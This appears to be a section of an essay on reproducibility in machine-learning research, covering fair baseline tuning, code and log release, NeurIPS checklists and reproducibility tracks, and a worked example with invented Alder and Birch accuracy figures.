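The retests of matrix factorization and min-p are good evidence that fair tuning can change a paper's conclusion. The MovieLens case shows why readers need to know the hyperparameter ranges searched as well as the number of settings tried.

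### Code, logs and commands

For each table entry, authors can release the configuration file, the log of the run and the command that started it. Readers can then find numbers that someone typed in by hand or that came from settings other than those in the paper. The checklist announced in Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), which NeurIPS adopted for code submissions that year, already includes a table of the main results with instructions for reproducing them. Eimer and colleagues go further and recommend a single program that runs every method, scores it and writes the finished table. Such a program takes time to build, but it prevents copying errors, and its authors can reuse it.

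The evidence that carefully packaged code makes results easier to reproduce is mixed. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had code and data, and five of the 15 that had only data. When some code was available, it made no visible difference whether it was poorly documented or incomplete. Problems with data mattered much more. The researchers could not reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset did not match the version online, or any of the four that did not describe how the data had been split.

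Seven papers with code is a very small sample, and the researchers were testing whether each paper's conclusions held, not tracing individual scores. Someone who wants to know where one baseline's 79.4% came from needs the script and the log.

If authors release the baseline's code along with the new method's, readers can compare the two setups line by line. They could find Alder's smaller image size this way. Authors who ran the baseline already have this code, so the extra work is mostly tidying it up. The NeurIPS checklist already defines the main results that authors should make reproducible as "your new method and baselines". Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code for both methods to correct the civil-war studies.

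### Help from outside

Before publishing, authors can ask the baseline's inventors to check the setup. This takes an email and some waiting, and can expose a wrong setting or a missing trick. The inventors want their method to score well, which balances the new authors' interest in a low baseline score. Gundersen and colleagues report that the success rate in Raff's reimplementations rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the original authors. The inventors may not reply, though. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share data on request, and 93% of them did not. Answering a question about a learning rate is easier than sending a dataset, and authors who get no answer can say so.

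Shared evaluation harnesses and maintained leaderboards make differences in data splits and scoring visible. Ritzert's lower rate of low baselines on OGB is some evidence that these tools help. Volunteers do most of the upkeep, which involves fixing bugs and checking submissions for years. Authors should still name the benchmark version, since maintainers sometimes make corrections that change the scores.

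A comparison is most convincing when someone with no stake in either method computes the results, but this also takes the most work. Kapoor and colleagues describe how two editors of a special issue of the journal *Socius* tried to verify its 12 papers before publication. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had verified seven. They checked only that the code produced the printed numbers, not that the comparisons were fair.

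An outside checker could save effort by rerunning a random sample of entries. If five of a table's 20 entries are wrong, a random sample of three has a 60% chance of including at least one wrong entry. The authors would still have to make all 20 entries runnable, because they could not know which three the checker would pick.

### The leaf-photograph table in checkable form

Suppose the Birch paper follows these practices. It tries 40 settings of Alder's original code, the same number as for Birch, and the original code's accuracy rises from 83.1% to 83.7%. It also tests both versions of Alder on the data split from the Alder paper, where the published score is 81.9%. As before, all the numbers are invented.

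| Method and provenance | Accuracy on Birch's split (%) | Score for each seed | Accuracy on Alder's split (%) | Settings tried | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, copied from the Alder paper | Not run | Not published | 81.9 | Not stated | None |
| Alder, original code, version 1.2 | 83.7 ± 0.9 | 83.3, 84.8, 82.5, 84.1, 83.8 | 82.1 | 40 | `alder_original` |
| Alder, reimplementation by Birch's authors | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 79.5, 78.3, 80.3, 79.0, 79.9 | 77.6 | 1 | `alder_rewrite` |
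| Birch, new method | 84.0 ± 0.8 | 84.6, 83.0, 84.0, 85.0, 83.4 | Not needed | 40 | `birch` |

Each folder holds the code, configuration file, command, logs of every run including the search, and predictions for each test photograph. The authors also publish the reply from Alder's inventors.

A reader can see within minutes that the reimplementation scores 4.3 points below the published result and is not a fair substitute for Alder. The original code closely matches the published result, and Birch beats the original code by only 0.3 points. The reader can calculate from the ten seed scores that this lead has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and that two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 60% of the time. The two configuration files show that Birch used images 256 pixels wide, while the reimplementation used images 128 pixels wide.

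If a run takes two hours on a graphics card, a reader could retrain each method with one seed in a few hours. That same afternoon, the reader could also have a language model build a simple baseline for the same split and score it against the saved predictions.

Repeating both searches and the final runs would take 2 × (40 + 5) = 90 runs, or 180 hours on one card. A patient reader could do that for leaf photographs, but only a well-funded laboratory could do it if each run trained a large language model. Widening the search ranges would take even longer.

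Birch has little reason to include this table voluntarily, because the table reduces its gain from 4.6 points to 0.3. Whether Birch includes it depends partly on what conferences require.

### What conferences require now

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors have to say whether they provide the code, data and exact commands for their main results. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, which could reveal a long search that the paper leaves out. But authors can answer "no" if they justify it, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. The checklist has no question about whether the baselines were tuned as much as the new method. In its code policy, NeurIPS "strongly" encourages authors to submit code that runs as it stands, but accepts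 that it may not if it needs specialised hardware or paid software.

Reviewers have even fewer obligations. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook does not require them to read the supplementary material, where authors put their code. Reviewers who want to run the code should use a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network, because nobody has checked it for security. They also may not give it to any language model the conference has not approved. This protects unpublished work, but it rules out many of the low-effort automated audits that might detect Alder's image size.

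Under the handbook, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper can also require the authors to address a critical missing baseline. However, the conference generally will not reject a paper over its comparison with work that appeared after 1 March 2026.

NeurIPS (2026) has stricter rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, where code is mandatory if a paper's main contribution is a tool for others to run. Other papers in the track may omit their code only with a written explanation, and reviewers may reject a paper if they cannot assess its claims without the code. Extending this rule to main-track papers that claim to beat a baseline would be a modest change.

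Checks made after publication have gained some prestige. This year the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, now an official NeurIPS track, gave its best paper award to Iversen and colleagues' audit of 100 NeurIPS papers, and an outstanding paper award to the critique of min-p. In NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), the organisers welcome confirmations as well as failures to reproduce. But they limit the track to claims published since 2025, so a retest of a ten-year-old baseline might not qualify, even if many authors still use that baseline. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings of the journal TMLR, not in those of NeurIPS.

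Some smaller conferences have similar tracks. *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* (Mauro, 2026) invited such studies to RecSys, the leading conference on recommender systems. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* lets researchers in text search submit failed reproductions, but not repeats of their own work.

### The proposal for a refutations track

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even if its numbers are reproducible. Much of the dispute over min-p, for example, concerned what the original results showed. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed that leading conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, and offered the min-p critique as a sample submission. Reviewers would look for rigorous, constructive work on a paper's central claims, and would give more credit for correcting influential papers. The criticised authors could respond during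 the review, and the conference would link the published critique to the original paper.

In one of their examples, a researcher discovered that the inventors of a new optimizer had badly tuned the standard optimizer they used as a baseline. He thought the field would not value a paper about this, so he described it only on Twitter, where few readers of the optimizer paper would find it. Readers are also less likely to find critiques in less prominent journals. One, in the online journal *Distill*, had 2% as many citations as the paper it answered.

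Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to their proposed track. One is that conferences already publish important critiques in their main tracks. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work or have ties to its authors, though they acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. They want reviewers to reject those, which seems workable, since reviewers already reject most papers for less serious faults.

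The more serious concern is that refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who reported that a defence against manipulated inputs did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Critics of baseline comparisons can easily make a mistake by tuning the baseline harder than the new method, which is the reverse of the original error. They should therefore publish their own budgets, logs and seed scores, as they expect authors to do.

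The reproducibility track has since met part of the demand, as the award for the min-p critique shows. But the organisers' call for papers includes no provision for linking a critique to the paper it criticises, so someone who downloads the original may never learn of the critique.

### Whether rules have helped

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Most of the increase came from code sharing, which rose from 13% to 69%, whereas open data was already common.

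Checklists cannot explain all of this, because the rise began years before NeurIPS introduced the first one in 2019. Coakley and colleagues compared the pace of improvement before and after each of the five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guideline. They looked at seven kinds of information, including code, data splits and hardware. The pace increased in only 15 of the 35 cases, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. The exception was hardware, which authors began to describe more often at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the pace rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

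This test could easily miss a real effect. A share that has already reached 90% can't keep rising at its old pace, and ICML's trend after its checklist is based on only two years. At NeurIPS the pace increased for five of the seven kinds of information, compared with 10 of 28 at the other conferences. The NeurIPS checklist may work better, but five or more out of seven would happen by chance 23% of the time. The hardware result suggests that a rule can change what authors report if the information is easy to supply and few had thought of including it, which is also true of tuning budgets.

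Kapoor and colleagues cite figures in which the share of NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from about half in 2018 to more than 75% in 2019, when the checklist was introduced. This earlier comparison seemed more favourable to checklists, but code sharing was already increasing, so it is unclear how much of the rise the checklist caused.

More sharing does not necessarily mean better baselines. Coakley and colleagues counted code as open if the paper linked to it, without testing the link, and none of their seven items concerned baselines. In an older study they cite, researchers could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it.

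Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any papers to get these figures. They multiplied the share of papers in each category by the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' small study. For 2024, when 64% of papers had code and data and 27% had only data, the calculation is

0.64 × 6/7 + 0.27 × 5/15 ≈ 0.64

Papers with private data add nothing to the total. The rate of six in seven is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 97%, and it comes from highly cited papers published by 2016. If the rate were 41%, as it was for the best AI agent in *RECLAIM*, the estimate for 2024 would fall to 35%. That may be too low, since a human expert or a stronger agent might have succeeded more often, but it shows how much the estimate depends on seven papers.

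### Small groups, secrets and old code

Equal tuning is hardest on groups with little computing power, and a rule requiring large searches could drive them out. Allowing small but equal tuning budgets would help. Eimer and colleagues also recommend surrogate benchmarks. To build one, somebody trains a model with many settings and publishes the scores, or a formula that predicts them. A student can then compare two tuning methods on a laptop in seconds. But surrogates can rank methods differently from the real experiment, and they are little use for a kind of network that nobody has trained yet.

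Companies that can't release their models or data can still state where each number came from and its tuning budget, and they can often publish the outputs they scored. Researchers with private data can release a synthetic imitation of it, as one study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm did. Readers can then run the code and look for bugs, though they can't confirm the reported numbers. Secrecy also explains less of the missing information than one might expect. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with industry authors to purely academic papers in 378 combinations of conference, year and kind of information. The industry papers were better documented in 200 of them and the academic papers in 177.

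Released code also stops working as software and hardware change. For its reproducibility track, NeurIPS recommends depositing code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier. This preserves the code, but not the graphics card it ran on or a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn. Logs and predictions last longer because people can read them without running anything, so they may be the only evidence left for an old baseline.

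Authors can also satisfy rules in form only. They could try 40 settings of a baseline within a range they know to be poor, or release code that fails on other computers. A specialist can spot the first trick if the authors publish the range, and random reruns would make the second risky. Kapoor and colleagues describe three levels of rules for journals. At the first, authors say whether their code and data are available. At the second, they must deposit both in a trusted repository. At the third, the journal checks before publication that the code and data produce the reported results. The NeurIPS main track is closest to the first level. The third would be much harder to satisfy in form only, but a badly tuned baseline would still pass.
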